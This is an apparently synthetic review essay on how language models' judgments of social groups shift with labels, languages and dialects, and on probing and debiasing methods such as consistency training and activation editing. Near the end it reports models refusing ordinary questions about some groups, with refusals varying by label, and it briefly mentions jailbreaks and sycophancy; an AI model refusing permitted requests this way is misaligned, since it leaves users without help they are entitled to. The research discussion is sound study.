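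Weak post-training seems to explain why a model refuses in one language and not in another better than it explains how the model judges groups when it answers. Le Jeune and colleagues found no clear relationship between the amount of training text in a language and the number of harmful associations, which were most numerous in Italian and Dutch. Most of the models that Nair and colleagues tested had smaller gaps in Hinglish than in English. Bhatnagar attributes the open models' results to safety training in English, but GPT-2 had no such training. Weak post-training does not fully explain refusals either, since Sonnet 4.6 refused only in Hindi.

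The model might also use the language to guess the user's country and adapt its answer to that reader. If so, the language should make no further difference once the user states the country. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested this with ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage. Two other models scored the advice from 1 (putting the family or group first) to 5 (putting the individual first). When the user had named a country, switching from English to that country's language changed the average score by −0.14 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, +0.14 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and +0.09 for GPT-5.4.

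GPT-5.4's change was not statistically significant, as this explanation predicts. The other two were significant, with p-values of 0.017 and 0.034, but that is borderline evidence when three models are tested. All three changes are small, so the models' guesses about the user's country could account for much of the effect of language on advice. They may account for less of the effect when a model describes groups. *When Do LLMs Generate Realistic Social Networks?* (2026) had a model choose friendships among the same set of characters, whom the prompt placed in the United States. Writing the prompt in Hindi made friendships between characters of the same religion considerably more common. But a Hindi prompt could still suggest a reader with Indian roots.

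A better test would be to ask the model in Arabic to rate the groups, and to tell it that the reader is, for instance, a Norwegian student practicing the language. If the ratings moved toward those given in Norwegian, the model would be adapting to the reader. If they stayed the same, the Arabic training text would be the more likely cause of the difference between the languages.

### When an answer should follow local norms

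Some differences between languages are reasonable. A person who asks in Arabic how important Islam is "for society" probably has an Arabic-speaking society in mind, where Islam is more important than in England. A higher score in Arabic may therefore be accurate for that society. Naming the country in every version of the question would remove the ambiguity, and asking separately how important and how positive a religion is would show which rating changes with the language.

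Conversational norms also differ between languages, and Anthropic says it isn't sure how much Claude's answers should vary. Praising a business plan more warmly in Hindi than in Russian may just be good manners. But if the Hindi speaker concludes that the plan is better than the Russian speaker does, the difference has affected the substance of the advice.

Advice about family life is a harder case. Jeripity Venkata compared the models' advice with surveys of people's values in each country, found the advice 0.76 points more individualist on average, and regards this gap as a bias toward Western values. Local customs matter to someone who has to live with the consequences of defying them, but a national average is a poor guide to what one person wants. A woman who asks whether to accept an arranged marriage may be asking because she disagrees with the people around her.

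Piper argues that a model should not become sexist to suit users with sexist views. The same reasoning applies to how a model judges the worth of a group's members. A model answering a question in Arabic about a gay colleague in Cairo may need to include information about Egyptian law or the risks of telling his family, but it has no reason to rate him as less honest or less deserving of help.

Even if what people owe a man in Cairo depends on the norms of his society, as a moral relativist might argue, the relevant society would be the one he lives in, which is the same whether someone asks about him in Arabic or in English.

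## What the shifts show about how models represent groups

GPT-5 valued people living in the United States without permission about 11 times as much when they were called "undocumented immigrants" as when they were called "illegal aliens". This doesn't show whether the model has one internal category for these people or only separate reactions to the two phrases. A developer who wanted to remove the effect could correct a single category once, but would have to correct separate reactions name by name.

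### Three hypotheses

The *single-category* hypothesis holds that a model has one internal category per group, which some names activate more reliably than others. Let J₀(q) be the model's judgment on question q about an unspecified person. For a name a of group g, the hypothesis is

J(q, a) = J₀(q) + r(a) V(q, g),

where V(q, g) is how much the category changes the answer, and r(a) is how strongly the name activates the category, from 0 to 1.

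Suppose a model rates an unspecified person 60 for both politeness and cooking, and rates "the English" 70 for politeness and 50 for cooking. If "Limeys" activates the category half as strongly, the model must rate Limeys 65 for politeness and 55 for cooking. It can't rate them 50 for politeness, because weaker activation makes a shift smaller without reversing its direction.

On the *word-association* hypothesis, the model has no category for the English at all. It has only learned what tends to accompany each word:

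J(q, a) = J₀(q) + A(q, a).

The group doesn't appear in this formula, so the ratings for "the English" put no limit on the ratings for "Limeys".

The *shared-features* hypothesis holds that a name activates several features, such as a country, a language or a stereotype, and that two names for one group have some of these in common. The model also reacts to its guess about who would use the name:

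J(q, a) = J₀(q) + Σ fₖ(a) wₖ(q) + s(q, a).

Here fₖ(a) is how strongly the name activates feature k, wₖ(q) is how much that feature changes the answer, and s(q, a) is the effect of the guess about the speaker.

This formula includes the other two as extreme cases. It becomes the single-category formula when each group has one feature and the model makes no guess about the speaker, and it amounts to word associations when no two names share a feature. The shared-features hypothesis is therefore the easiest to fit to any results, and it deserves support only if neither extreme case fits them.

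| Test | Single category | Word associations | Shared features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare shifts under two names | Same direction on every question | No necessary relation | Related, with some reversals |
| Train a classifier of internal states on one name and try it on the other | Works if the other name activates the category | Fails | Works partly |
| Alter the internal states linked with one name | Changes judgments under both names | Changes judgments under one name | Changes both, but not equally |
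| Say that a clerk picked the name at random | No change | No change | Label effect shrinks |

### How researchers look inside a model

A language model represents each piece of text as a list of numbers, called its *activations*, and revises the list in a series of layers. The list typically has 4,096 numbers in a model with about 8 billion parameters.

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that takes these numbers as its input. A researcher collects activations from texts about different groups, and a computer finds weights that make the sum

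w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

high for one group and low for the others, where the h's are the activations. The weights define a *direction*, and the sum measures how far the activations point that way.

Researchers can also check which words a direction makes more probable. After the last layer, the model compares its activations with a stored list of numbers for each word to calculate how probable that word is. A researcher can make the same comparison with a probe's direction or a single neuron's output. If "Haiti" and "Caribbean" score highest, adding that direction makes those words more probable. This method doesn't show which words in a prompt activate the direction.

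To find out whether activations affect an answer, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the model answers differently. They can replace the activations with those from another prompt, or add or remove a direction.

### Why finding a category isn't enough

If a probe can identify which group a text is about, the activations contain enough information to identify the group, but that information may simply be the wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examines probes that predicted a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B. A classifier that used only the words and letter sequences of the conversations, with no language model, did almost as well on every attribute. A probe could likewise distinguish "Limeys" from "Germans" just because the words differ.

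A model may have real information about groups but make little use of it in its answers. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) compared 169 groups, such as Asian Hindus and Democrats aged 18 to 29. For each pair, it measured how much the groups' answers differed in Pew surveys and how far apart their descriptions were in Mistral-7B's activations. The correlation between the two sets of distances reached 0.63, so the model represented fairly well which groups think alike. Yet replacing the whole identity in a prompt moved the model's predicted survey answers by less than 2% of their average error.

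Altering activations had its clearest effect for combinations of race and political ideology, where the map's accuracy was among the lowest. Robbani ran these interventions only on Mistral-7B and one layer at a time, so other layers might hold the same information and compensate for the change.

A probe may also rely on different features than the model does. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines a probe that separates true statements from false ones. Altering features chosen by both their alignment with the probe and how active they were changed the model's behavior in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times the rate for features chosen by alignment alone.

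Negative results can also mislead. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), the same gender probe on the same model scored 0.70 on one collection of texts and 0.55 on a smaller one with fewer mentions of gender. Guessing would score 0.5. A weak score therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks a category, and a failed intervention doesn't prove it either. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) tests probes for people's birth years in Llama-2-7B, where earlier work had found a direction that changes the model's answers. If adding a probe's direction has no effect in that model, the probe has picked the wrong direction.

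### Race in toxic statements and medical notes

In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) used all three techniques to study race and ethnicity in Qwen2.5-7B (China), Mistral-7B (France) and Llama-3.1-8B (United States).

The researchers first trained probes on machine-written statements, many of them toxic, about Asian, Black, Latino and Native American people. The probes identified the group about 75% of the time. The researchers then searched each model's last four layers for neurons whose output pointed in a similar direction to the probe's and kept those whose top words clearly fit the group.

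Because of that last step, the words the neurons promote should match the groups, so the variety of the words is more informative. One of Llama's neurons for Asian people promoted "Chinese" and "Beijing", while another promoted surnames such as "Huang" and "Wang". In all three models, neurons linked with Native Americans promoted words such as "colonial". The neurons also varied in selectivity. Those for Latinos responded strongly to statements about Latinos in Llama and Qwen, but those for Asian and Native American people often responded weakly to statements about those groups.

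The second set of texts came from hospital notes. Some mentioned a patient's race directly, while others only implied it, for instance by saying the patient needed a Spanish interpreter. Hu and colleagues trained separate probes on the two kinds of note. For Black patients, the direct probes promoted words such as "African" and "black", and the indirect ones promoted "Haiti" and "Caribbean". For White patients, the indirect probes promoted "Russia" and "Moscow".

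Much of this contrast comes from the notes. Their indirect mentions were languages and countries, so a probe trained on them was bound to find countries, and Russian was the most common language mentioned for White patients. The notes are a weaker explanation for the overlap between direct and indirect mentions. Llama's "Chinese" and "Beijing" neuron appeared for both, and so did one that promoted "African" and "Afro". There would be little reason to expect this if the model had only separate associations for each word.

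The researchers then asked the models to infer patients' race from the indirect notes. Llama labeled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. Qwen made the same mistake 27 times. Mistral's most common mistake was labeling White patients as Black, which it did 16 times.

The researchers took the notes that the models had misclassified this way and altered the neurons associated with the wrongly chosen group. They multiplied positive activations by −5 and negative ones by 5, so that every neuron worked against the words it usually promotes. Altering the neurons found from direct mentions eliminated the most common wrong answer in every model and raised the share of correct answers to 100% for Qwen, 75% for Mistral and about 80% for Llama. Altering the neurons found from indirect mentions left some of the bias. Hu and colleagues conclude that a small set of neurons can't fully explain or control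 biased behavior.

The success with the direct neurons doesn't show that those neurons caused the mistakes. When Llama labeled White patients Asian, its direct neurons for Asian people had an average activation of −0.59, so they were already making "Asian" less probable. The intervention strengthened that effect, which could correct the answer whatever had caused the error. In Qwen, the equivalent neurons were very active during these errors (5.85), but they were about as active when the model classified White patients correctly (6.04). Setting the neurons to zero would better test whether they cause the error. A further test could check whether the intervention makes the models misclassify Asian patients.

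### Different hints of the same identity

If a model has one category per group, a probe trained on one kind of hint should work on another. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this for 13 user attributes, including gender, home continent and income, but not race. They trained some probes on short requests that began with an explicit cue to the user's identity, and others on real conversations labeled with the model's own answers to questions about the user. The table shows the range of average F1 scores across three models.

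| Probe trained on | Tested on explicit cues | Tested on conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit cues | 0.98–0.99 | 0.39–0.43 |
| Conversations | 0.58–0.72 | 0.70–0.72 |

Random guessing would score at most about 0.34, given how many values each attribute had, so on real conversations the probes trained on explicit cues did not do much better than guessing. They may have learned the exact wording of the cues, which was repeated across many requests. The probes trained on conversations had no such repeated wording to learn, and they also worked moderately well on explicit cues, as one would expect if the two kinds of hint share some features.

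The attributes also overlapped. When Holmov and colleagues altered Llama's activations to change its view of one attribute, 78% of its answers about that attribute changed, but so did 37% of its answers about the other twelve. A random alteration of the same size changed 13%.

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, studied subtler hints, such as a user mentioning Kwanzaa, a holiday that many Black Americans celebrate. They gave five models pairs of conversations on the same topics, one with hints and one without, and asked for film recommendations. The more the hints changed a model's activations, the more they tended to change its recommendations, with a correlation of up to 0.87.

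Some conversations hinted at two attributes, such as race and gender. The researchers tried to reconstruct the change in activations from the changes in two matching conversations that each hinted at only one attribute. The reconstructions scored 0.65 on average, where 1 is perfect. The average score fell to about 0.1 when they used the changes from a different set of conversations that hinted at the same two attributes. If every hint that a user is Black activated the same category and did little else, the changes from other conversations with such hints should have worked much better.

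Still, the conversations shared a direction for race, which Yan and colleagues found by averaging the changes and then suppressed in Qwen3-8B. At the strongest setting, the share of recommendations linked to the user's implied race fell by 9 to 13 percentage points, whereas suppressing a random direction had almost no effect. In conversations that also hinted at age, the share linked to age fell by about 10 points too, so the direction wasn't specific to race.

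The shared direction may represent topics associated with a group of people rather than the group itself. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't distinguish between the two. For example, a model that recommends films about Black history after a mention of Kwanzaa may just be recommending films on a related subject.

*It's How You Ask* (2026) reports a result that the single-category hypothesis doesn't easily explain. The researchers wrote prompts in styles associated with women or men and signed them with a woman's or a man's name. The style changed the models' answers, but the name had almost no effect. A first name is usually a clearer sign of gender than a writing style, so if both affected the answers through one gender category, the name should have had the larger effect. The models may have been responding to the style itself.

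Tonneau and colleagues found that some pairs of cues reverse the direction of racial bias. This is also evidence against the idea that a model represents a group as a single category, although changing the conversation or dialect alters more in a prompt than the user's apparent race.

### One person under several names

People and organizations also have several names, and it is easier to establish that two of these refer to the same thing than for names of groups. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models about 14,672 facts, using for each fact the title of the relevant Wikipedia article and other names that redirect to it. Pythia-12B correctly answered that David Guetta is a DJ, but said that Jack Back, a pseudonym of his, is an actor. In a preliminary test, 23.7% of that model's pairs of answers were inconsistent.

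Alternative names and abbreviations reduced consistency the most, and changes in spelling or punctuation reduced it the least. Larger models were often more consistent, but none was fully consistent. The study included no models newer than 2025, and models from late 2026 may well be more consistent.

The models' training text suggests that they connect some of what they learn about a person or thing under different names, although these failures look like word associations. For ten of the models, Nishida and colleagues could estimate how often each person or thing appeared in that text, both under the name in the question and under all its names together. If a model learned about each name separately, only the frequency of the name in the question should predict accuracy. But the total frequency still predicted accuracy after the researchers controlled for the frequency of that name, with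 correlations between 0.06 and 0.15.

Those correlations are small, and they have another possible explanation. An article that introduces David Guetta by his full name may call him "Guetta" from then on, so the count for "David Guetta" understates how much the model has read in connection with that name. This explanation accounts less well for why the total also mattered for names such as "Jack Back".

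In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) looked for the same kind of sharing in activations. They tested five models to see whether mentions of the same person or thing, such as "Barack Obama" and "Obama" in different sentences, form a cluster. The score is high if the cluster includes most mentions of that entity and few of any other. For entities with several names, the models scored between 0.66 and 0.8, well above simpler word representations.

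The score fell when the names looked very different, to only 0.5 in Llama-2 7B for the basketball team Saski Baskonia, also known as Taugrés. Even 0.5 may overstate how well the model connects the two names, because sentences about either one are likely to mention basketball and could cluster for that reason.

"Undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens" share no words, and which one people use tends to depend on their politics. For both reasons, the phrases should be harder for a model to connect than "Obama" and "Barack Obama". A researcher could control for topic by putting the two phrases into identical sentences before comparing the model's activations.

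### Dialects and languages

Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, found that a probe could identify from the activations whether a question was in African American English or standard English, with at least 99% accuracy in all nine models. A model's tokenizer, which splits text into pieces, often splits dialect spellings differently, so the probe might only have been detecting the splits. To test this, Yang fed the models the same text one character at a time, and the probe was still at least 86% accurate.

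That rules out the usual tokenizer as the only source of the signal, but the two versions still differed in words and grammar. The activations could record that a text contains "ain't" without linking the word to Black Americans, as may have happened with OLMo in Tonneau and colleagues' experiment.

Yang also compared the activations for standard English sentences with those for the same sentences in several dialects, with typing errors, and in six other languages, including French, Chinese and Yoruba. The activations started out quite different, became much more similar in the middle layers, and diverged again near the output. This suggests that models partly convert different wordings and languages into a common form before producing an answer.

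Two texts can produce very similar activations in a model and still lead to different answers. On reasoning questions, the African American English versions had activations closer to those of the standard English versions than the misspelled or translated versions did. Yet accuracy fell by 3.1 percentage points for the dialect and by at most 1.2 points for the others.

Hu and colleagues found neurons that offer more direct evidence about groups. One neuron in Qwen promoted the English, Chinese and Japanese words for Asia, and one in Mistral promoted "Black" in English and Chinese. But interpreting a neuron by the words it promotes only shows its effect on the output. To show that models use the same features to understand a group's name in two languages, researchers would have to enter the name in each language and check whether the same neurons activate.

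Even if a model shares its categories for groups across languages, the sharing must be incomplete. If it used the same category for a group in every language, the large differences between the Hindi and English answers in *Lost in Translation* would be hard to explain.

### A word that fails to activate a category

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for part of the single-category hypothesis. It compared Llama 3 70B before and after post-training. In explicit questions, the model rated its agreement with statements linking "black" or "white" to words such as "revolver". In implicit questions, it matched "black" and "white" with such words itself.

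Post-training reduced agreement with the explicit associations from 49.6% to 8.1%. But the share of implicit answers that matched "black" with negative words, guilt or weapons rose from 64.1% to 91.4%, where 50% would mean no preference.

Sun and colleagues suspected that the post-trained model was reading "black" as a color. To check, they took the activations for "black" and "white" from the implicit prompts and inserted them into a question that asked whether something referred to race or color. This part of the study used the smaller Llama 3 8B. They calculated

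blindness = (change in the probability of "color") − (change in the probability of "race").

| Source of the activations | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white" | −0.02 | 0.19 |
| "Black" and "white", clearly as colors | −0.02 | 0.19 |
| Names such as DeShawn and Jake | −0.04 | −0.35 |

After post-training, the model treated the ambiguous words "black" and "white" almost exactly as it treated colors, but it connected the names with race more strongly than before. How the model reads the ambiguous words affects its answers. When the researchers replaced the activations for "black" and "white" with those from the phrase "Race: black and white", the share of biased answers fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Training the model on 431 examples in which the two words referred to race reduced the share to 42.4%.

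Sun and colleagues conclude that post-training can make models blind to race and therefore more biased. They count an answer as biased if someone could plausibly read it as being about race. But a model that reads "black" as a color may be drawing on expressions such as "black mark" rather than judging Black people. When the prompts used first names instead, only 38.5% of the 70B model's answers went against the Black names, fewer than random choice would give. The study is therefore stronger evidence that a word can fail to activate a racial category than that post-training makes models more prejudiced.

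The same mechanism could explain part of the gap that Hofmann and colleagues found between how models judge Black Americans when the group is named and how they judge speakers of its dialect. If post-training teaches a model to respond cautiously when its category for Black Americans is active, and the dialect rarely activates that category, the training will have little effect on how the model judges the dialect's speakers.

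Few names for groups are as ambiguous as "black". This explanation probably doesn't apply to "Limeys", which has no common second meaning. "Aliens" can also mean extraterrestrials, so a researcher could use Sun and colleagues' method to test whether a model represents "illegal aliens" only as immigrants or partly as extraterrestrials.

### Which hypothesis fits best

The shared-features hypothesis fits the evidence best. Word associations alone can't easily explain why some of the same neurons respond to direct and indirect mentions of race, or why a model answers better about someone who often appears under other names. A single category can't easily explain why hints of the same identity change activations so differently from one conversation to the next. It also can't easily explain why GPT-5 valued undocumented immigrants above native-born Americans and illegal aliens below them, since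 a name that evokes the category more weakly should only make the shift smaller. Confirming that this is a reversal would require measuring the value GPT-5 places on an unspecified person.

This verdict is tentative because most of the evidence about models' internals comes from open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and much of it concerns individual people, users or dialects rather than names for groups. The shared-features formula is also so flexible that it would fit almost any mixed results.

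The model's guess about the speaker is the least tested part of the hypothesis. Holmov and colleagues' results suggest that models form a view of their users that can influence the models' answers, and Blandfort and colleagues found that models change moral choices to suit a user's stated wishes. But neither study shows that a name such as "illegal aliens" affects judgments because of what it suggests about the person using it. Telling the model that a clerk, rather than the user, chose the name would test this.

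To test the rest of the hypothesis, researchers could train a probe to distinguish "Inuit", "Sámi" and "Roma" in identical sentences, then try it on "Eskimos" (with Greenland specified), "Lapps" and "Gypsies". If the model relies on word associations, the probe should do no better than guessing. If the probe works, the researchers could remove the directions it found and ask the model to rate each group under both names. The differences between groups should disappear under both sets of names if the model uses a single category for each group. If they only shrink under the outsiders' names, the two sets of names share some features but not all, and a developer who had corrected a model's judgments of "Roma" would still have to check its judgments of "Gypsies".

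## Training and editing models so that the name matters only where it should

If a model judges Luis differently when he is called "Hispanic" than when he is called "Latino", a developer can train it to give the same answer for both names or alter its activations as it answers. Researchers have tried both methods, almost always to make a model treat two groups or two dialects alike. The same methods should apply to two names for one group. However, a model trained to ignore names might also miss what a slur conveys about the person using it.

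### A penalty on the difference between two answers

Training adjusts a model to reduce a number called the *loss*, which is high when its answers are bad. To make a model consistent, a developer writes pairs of prompts that differ only in the label and adds a second term to the loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × d(answer to x, answer to x′).

Here x and x′ are the two prompts, d measures the distance between the answers, and λ sets how much consistency counts.

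Suppose that Luis repaid his loan, and that the model had given this an 80% probability with "Hispanic" in his file and 60% with "Latino". The ordinary loss on the first prompt is −ln 0.8, or 0.22. A common choice for d is the gap between the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which are 1.39 and 0.41. With λ = 1, the penalty is 0.98 and the total loss is 1.20. If the model gives 80% under both names, the penalty is zero and the total falls to 0.22. The penalty would also be zero if the model gave 5% both times, because it measures only whether the answers match, but the ordinary loss, which measures accuracy, would then be 3.00.

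Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, called this method *counterfactual logit pairing* and used it on a classifier that scored online comments for toxicity. The original classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance. After training with a large λ, both sentences scored 14%. The second sentence is harmless, so the penalty equalized the scores partly by making one of them less accurate.

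The penalty worked mainly for the words in the training pairs. On harmless comments, it reduced the average score gap from swapping one of those words for another from 0.140 to 0.002. For identity words that the researchers had left out of training, the gap fell only from 0.091 to 0.076. Adding swapped copies of comments to the training data alone left a gap of 0.127 for the trained words.

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the new classifier missed more toxic comments that mentioned a group. It missed 83 that the original had caught, and caught 20 that the original had missed. In 27 of the 83, the choice of word helped make the comment toxic. "That's so gay", for instance, is a common insult, unlike "That's so straight".

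Garg and colleagues tried to protect comments like these by applying the penalty only to harmless ones. The gap on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029, because training had made the classifier's internal representations of the identity words much more alike. So a developer who wants a model to keep recognizing slurs can't rely on leaving the relevant questions out of the penalty.

### Consistency training

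A chatbot's answer is a text rather than a single score, so the distance between two answers is harder to define. One solution is to take the model's own answer y to a reference prompt and train the model to give that answer to the other versions too. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) gives the loss as

loss = −Σ log P(y | x),

summed over the other versions x. Researchers call this family of methods *consistency training*. They have used it mostly to stop models from agreeing with whatever a user believes and to resist jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) compared it with a variant that matches the model's activations instead of its answers. Matching answers gave better protection against jailbreaks, while matching activations had almost no effect on how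 often the model refused harmless requests.

These methods need a reference prompt that the model already answers well. When the problem is a user's misleading hint, the developer can create one by deleting the hint. With two names for a group, there may be no obvious reference, and training the model's answers about "Roma" to match its answers about "Gypsies" could spread the worse judgment to both. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) warns more generally that training a model on its own answers can strengthen a bad habit it already has. A safer target might be the model's answer about the same person with no group named, provided that answer is reasonable.

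Consistency training can also make a model ignore useful information. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained two small models with four versions of the method to resist hints such as "I believe the answer is B". All four reduced the influence of hints, but by about as much when the hint was right as when it was wrong. When the researchers adjusted one method's training answers to account for whether the hint was right, resistance to hints weakened overall instead of becoming more selective.

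The hint's position also mattered. The hint always came before the question in training, and when the researchers moved it to the end of the prompt, two of the methods removed less than a tenth of its harmful effect. Training with hints in several positions made one method work at the end of the prompt too, but that method still suppressed right and wrong hints alike.

A group's name should be easier to handle selectively than these hints. Right and wrong hints look the same, so a model can tell them apart only if it already knows something about the answer. With a slur, the model can tell from the question whether the word is relevant, because the question is about either the group or the author.

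### Comparing how good two answers are

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) dealt with open-ended answers more directly. The researchers, mostly at Meta, collected about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differed only in race (Black or White) or gender, and labeled each pair by whether the difference should affect the answer. They started with a small model they had fine-tuned on conversations that didn't mention people. It treated the two prompts in a pair much alike but wasn't very helpful.

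The researchers then used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to write answers that a separate *reward model* scores highly. The model became more helpful, but its answers to paired prompts differed more than before. The reward model contributed to this by giving the same answer a higher score when the prompt described a White person or a man.

The simplest remedy tested penalized differences between the model's next-word probabilities under the two prompts. It worked well on forced-choice tests but much less well on open-ended answers. Those answers began alike but then diverged and included stray phrases about race or gender. An auditor who asked only yes-or-no questions would have missed this.

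A better remedy left the wording free and compared the answers' quality. If μ and μ′ are the average rewards for answers to the two prompts, the penalty is

½(μ − μ′)².

With averages of 3.0 for a woman's prompt and 2.4 for a man's, the penalty is ½ × 0.6², or 0.18. But a reward model learns only to rank answers to the same prompt, so the two averages may not be comparable. Demir and colleagues therefore changed the gendered words in the answers written for the man and scored both sets under the woman's prompt. They also did the reverse under the man's prompt.

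This version got the best scores from three language models that judged the answers for differences in substance and tone, among other things. It was also about as helpful as a model given ordinary training. But none of the methods restored the starting model's consistency, and they only slowed the growth of the differences.

In further runs, the researchers added prompts for which race or gender should affect the answer, and applied the penalty only to the pairs for which it shouldn't. The quality of the answers that should differ didn't drop. This is the most encouraging evidence that training can be selective, but it comes from one model with 4 billion parameters, and the pairs compared different groups rather than different names for the same group.

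### Training on dialects

Kondapally and colleagues, who found that models were more biased when they rated the standard English and African American English versions of a tweet together, also tried to remove this bias through fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to give both versions the score it had originally given the standard English one. If it had rated the standard English version 4 for intelligence and the African American English version 3, the target for both became 4. They chose the standard English scores because those were less negative, and say they don't regard standard English as the norm.

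When the model rated one tweet at a time, the effect size d fell for about half of the 12 traits and rose for others. When it compared tweets side by side, the results were mixed. The training used only single ratings, so the model may have learned to be consistent in that format without learning to compare fairly.

Some of the increases may also come from the measure, d, which divides the average gap by the standard deviation. If training cut the average gap from 0.10 to 0.05 points and the standard deviation from 0.50 to 0.10, d would rise from 0.2 to 0.5 even though the gap had halved. The average gaps before and after training would be easier to interpret.

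Ordinary training on human preferences does less to change a model's associations with a dialect, as Hofmann and colleagues' results for GPT-3.5 suggested. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, trained Llama 3 8B themselves, using three common methods and a large set of human judgments about which answers were more helpful or less harmful. The model's associations with African American English barely changed, while its associations with named racial groups changed more. Translating the training examples into African American English didn't alter this general pattern.

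Barnhart and colleagues also report that a model's biases are harder to change if it is first fine-tuned on ordinary instructions. In tests with texts matched for meaning, later preference training made the average adjective about 19% more probable for African American English relative to standard English in the model without this fine-tuning, and about 5% more probable in the model with it (shifts of 0.175 and 0.053 on a logarithmic scale). This average includes both favorable and unfavorable adjectives, so it measures how much the model changed but can't show whether it became fairer.

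This training did not require the model to judge two writers the same way. People who compare two replies to one request never see how the model would have replied to the same request in another dialect. The study is therefore good evidence that general feedback is not enough, but it provides little evidence about what a paired penalty could achieve.

### Editing a model's activations

Changing activations while a model runs requires no further training. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used this approach in hiring tests. They averaged a model's activations over texts about Black people and over texts about White people, and took the difference as a direction for race. They found a direction for gender in the same way. For each direction u, scaled to length 1, they changed every activation v to

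v′ = v − (v·u − b)u,

where v·u is how far the activation points along the direction and b is the midpoint between the two groups. If texts about one group average 6 along the direction and texts about the other average 2, then b is 4. An activation at 6.5 moves to 4, and so does one at 1. Everything unrelated to the direction stays as it was.

The hiring prompts included instructions not to discriminate. These worked in a simple test, where the gaps in interview rates between groups were below 2 percentage points for all four open models. When the researchers added realistic details about an employer, such as its location and culture, the instructions no longer worked reliably. Mistral Small 24B's interview rate was 11 points higher for Black candidates than for White candidates with the same résumés. Wherever a bias appeared, it favored Black candidates over White ones and women over men.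 Editing the models' activations usually reduced the gaps to less than 1 point, and always to less than 2.5.

Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B.

The edit worked on a kind of cue that the researchers hadn't used to find it, which is the most useful result for the question of names. Some résumés gave no name but mentioned an alumni network at Howard or Morehouse, historically Black institutions, or at Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly White. The models favored the résumés that mentioned Howard or Morehouse, and the edit largely removed the gap. Colleges differ in more than race, but a direction found from other texts about race probably wouldn't correct a preference unrelated to race. This result fits the hypothesis that different cues activate some shared features. The edit also carried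 over to new cues much better than the training of Garg and colleagues did to new words.

A similar edit could target a label effect. A researcher would put "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens" into identical sentences, average the activations for each phrase, and move both to the midpoint. This would suit a model deciding who gets medical help, but it would be a poor choice for a model moderating posts because it might also remove what "illegal aliens" suggests about the writer. Karvonen and Marks applied their edit to every piece of text in every layer, so a developer who wanted a selective edit would have to switch it on only for certain tasks.

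*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports an edit that adds a direction instead of neutralizing one. The researchers subtracted the average activations for standard English from those for African American English, then added some of the result to four layers in each of six models. They wanted the models to stop "correcting" the dialect when continuing a text.

When given a text in African American English, the edited models chose a continuation in the same dialect 18 to 24 percentage points more often than before. The share of tweets whose two versions received the same sentiment label (positive, negative or neutral) rose by 0.04 to 0.14, compared with at most 0.05 for fine-tuning, but never exceeded 0.86. Five of the models became less than 5% worse at predicting standard English, as measured by perplexity, but Phi-3 became 19.4% worse.

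The study doesn't report how the models judged the writers. Adding the dialect's direction makes a model treat a text more like African American English, and it could also trigger the stereotypes if they lie along the same direction. Repeating Hofmann and colleagues' test with the edit applied would show whether it does.

Written rules take less work than any of these methods. A company might tell its model to use neutral terms instead of loaded ones, but that rule would govern only how the model refers to people. The model could write "undocumented immigrants" in reply to a user who wrote "illegal aliens" and still give those people less weight because of the user's phrase. The hiring tests also suggest that a rule about the judgment itself, such as an instruction to ignore race, may work in a simple prompt but fail in a detailed one.

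### How a repair can mislead

A repair that reduces one gap may leave others unchanged or widen them. In *The Illusion of Debiasing*, Feng, Fang and Evans (2026) told three models to act as people with certain personalities, such as someone forgiving and patient, and measured how positively the models wrote about different groups on a scale from −1 to 1. Many personas changed the tone for every group at once, so the differences between groups stayed largely unchanged.

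The study gives only weak evidence for the researchers' conclusion that personas redistribute bias. With GPT-4o-mini, the average gap between racial groups narrowed by up to 0.11, while the gap between religious groups widened by up to 0.10. But the largest narrowing came from an agreeable persona and the largest widening from an emotional one, so these figures don't show that narrowing one gap widened the other. Most of the 144 combinations of model, persona and type of group showed no detectable change, and about 7 would appear to change by chance at the usual 95% threshold. The study does give good reason to doubt that a kinder persona makes a model fairer. Because it tested prompts, it doesn't show that training or editing redistributes bias.

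Refusals can make a model look fairer than it is. In *Silenced Biases*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) found that models that decline to answer questions about groups can still strongly prefer some of those groups to others. A tester who leaves refusals out of the average, or counts them as fair answers, may therefore report that training made a model fairer when it taught the model to decline. Whether a model refuses can also depend on the label. If it answers questions about "undocumented immigrants" but declines the same questions about "illegal aliens", users who write the second term get no help, even if the model's remaining ratings are equal.

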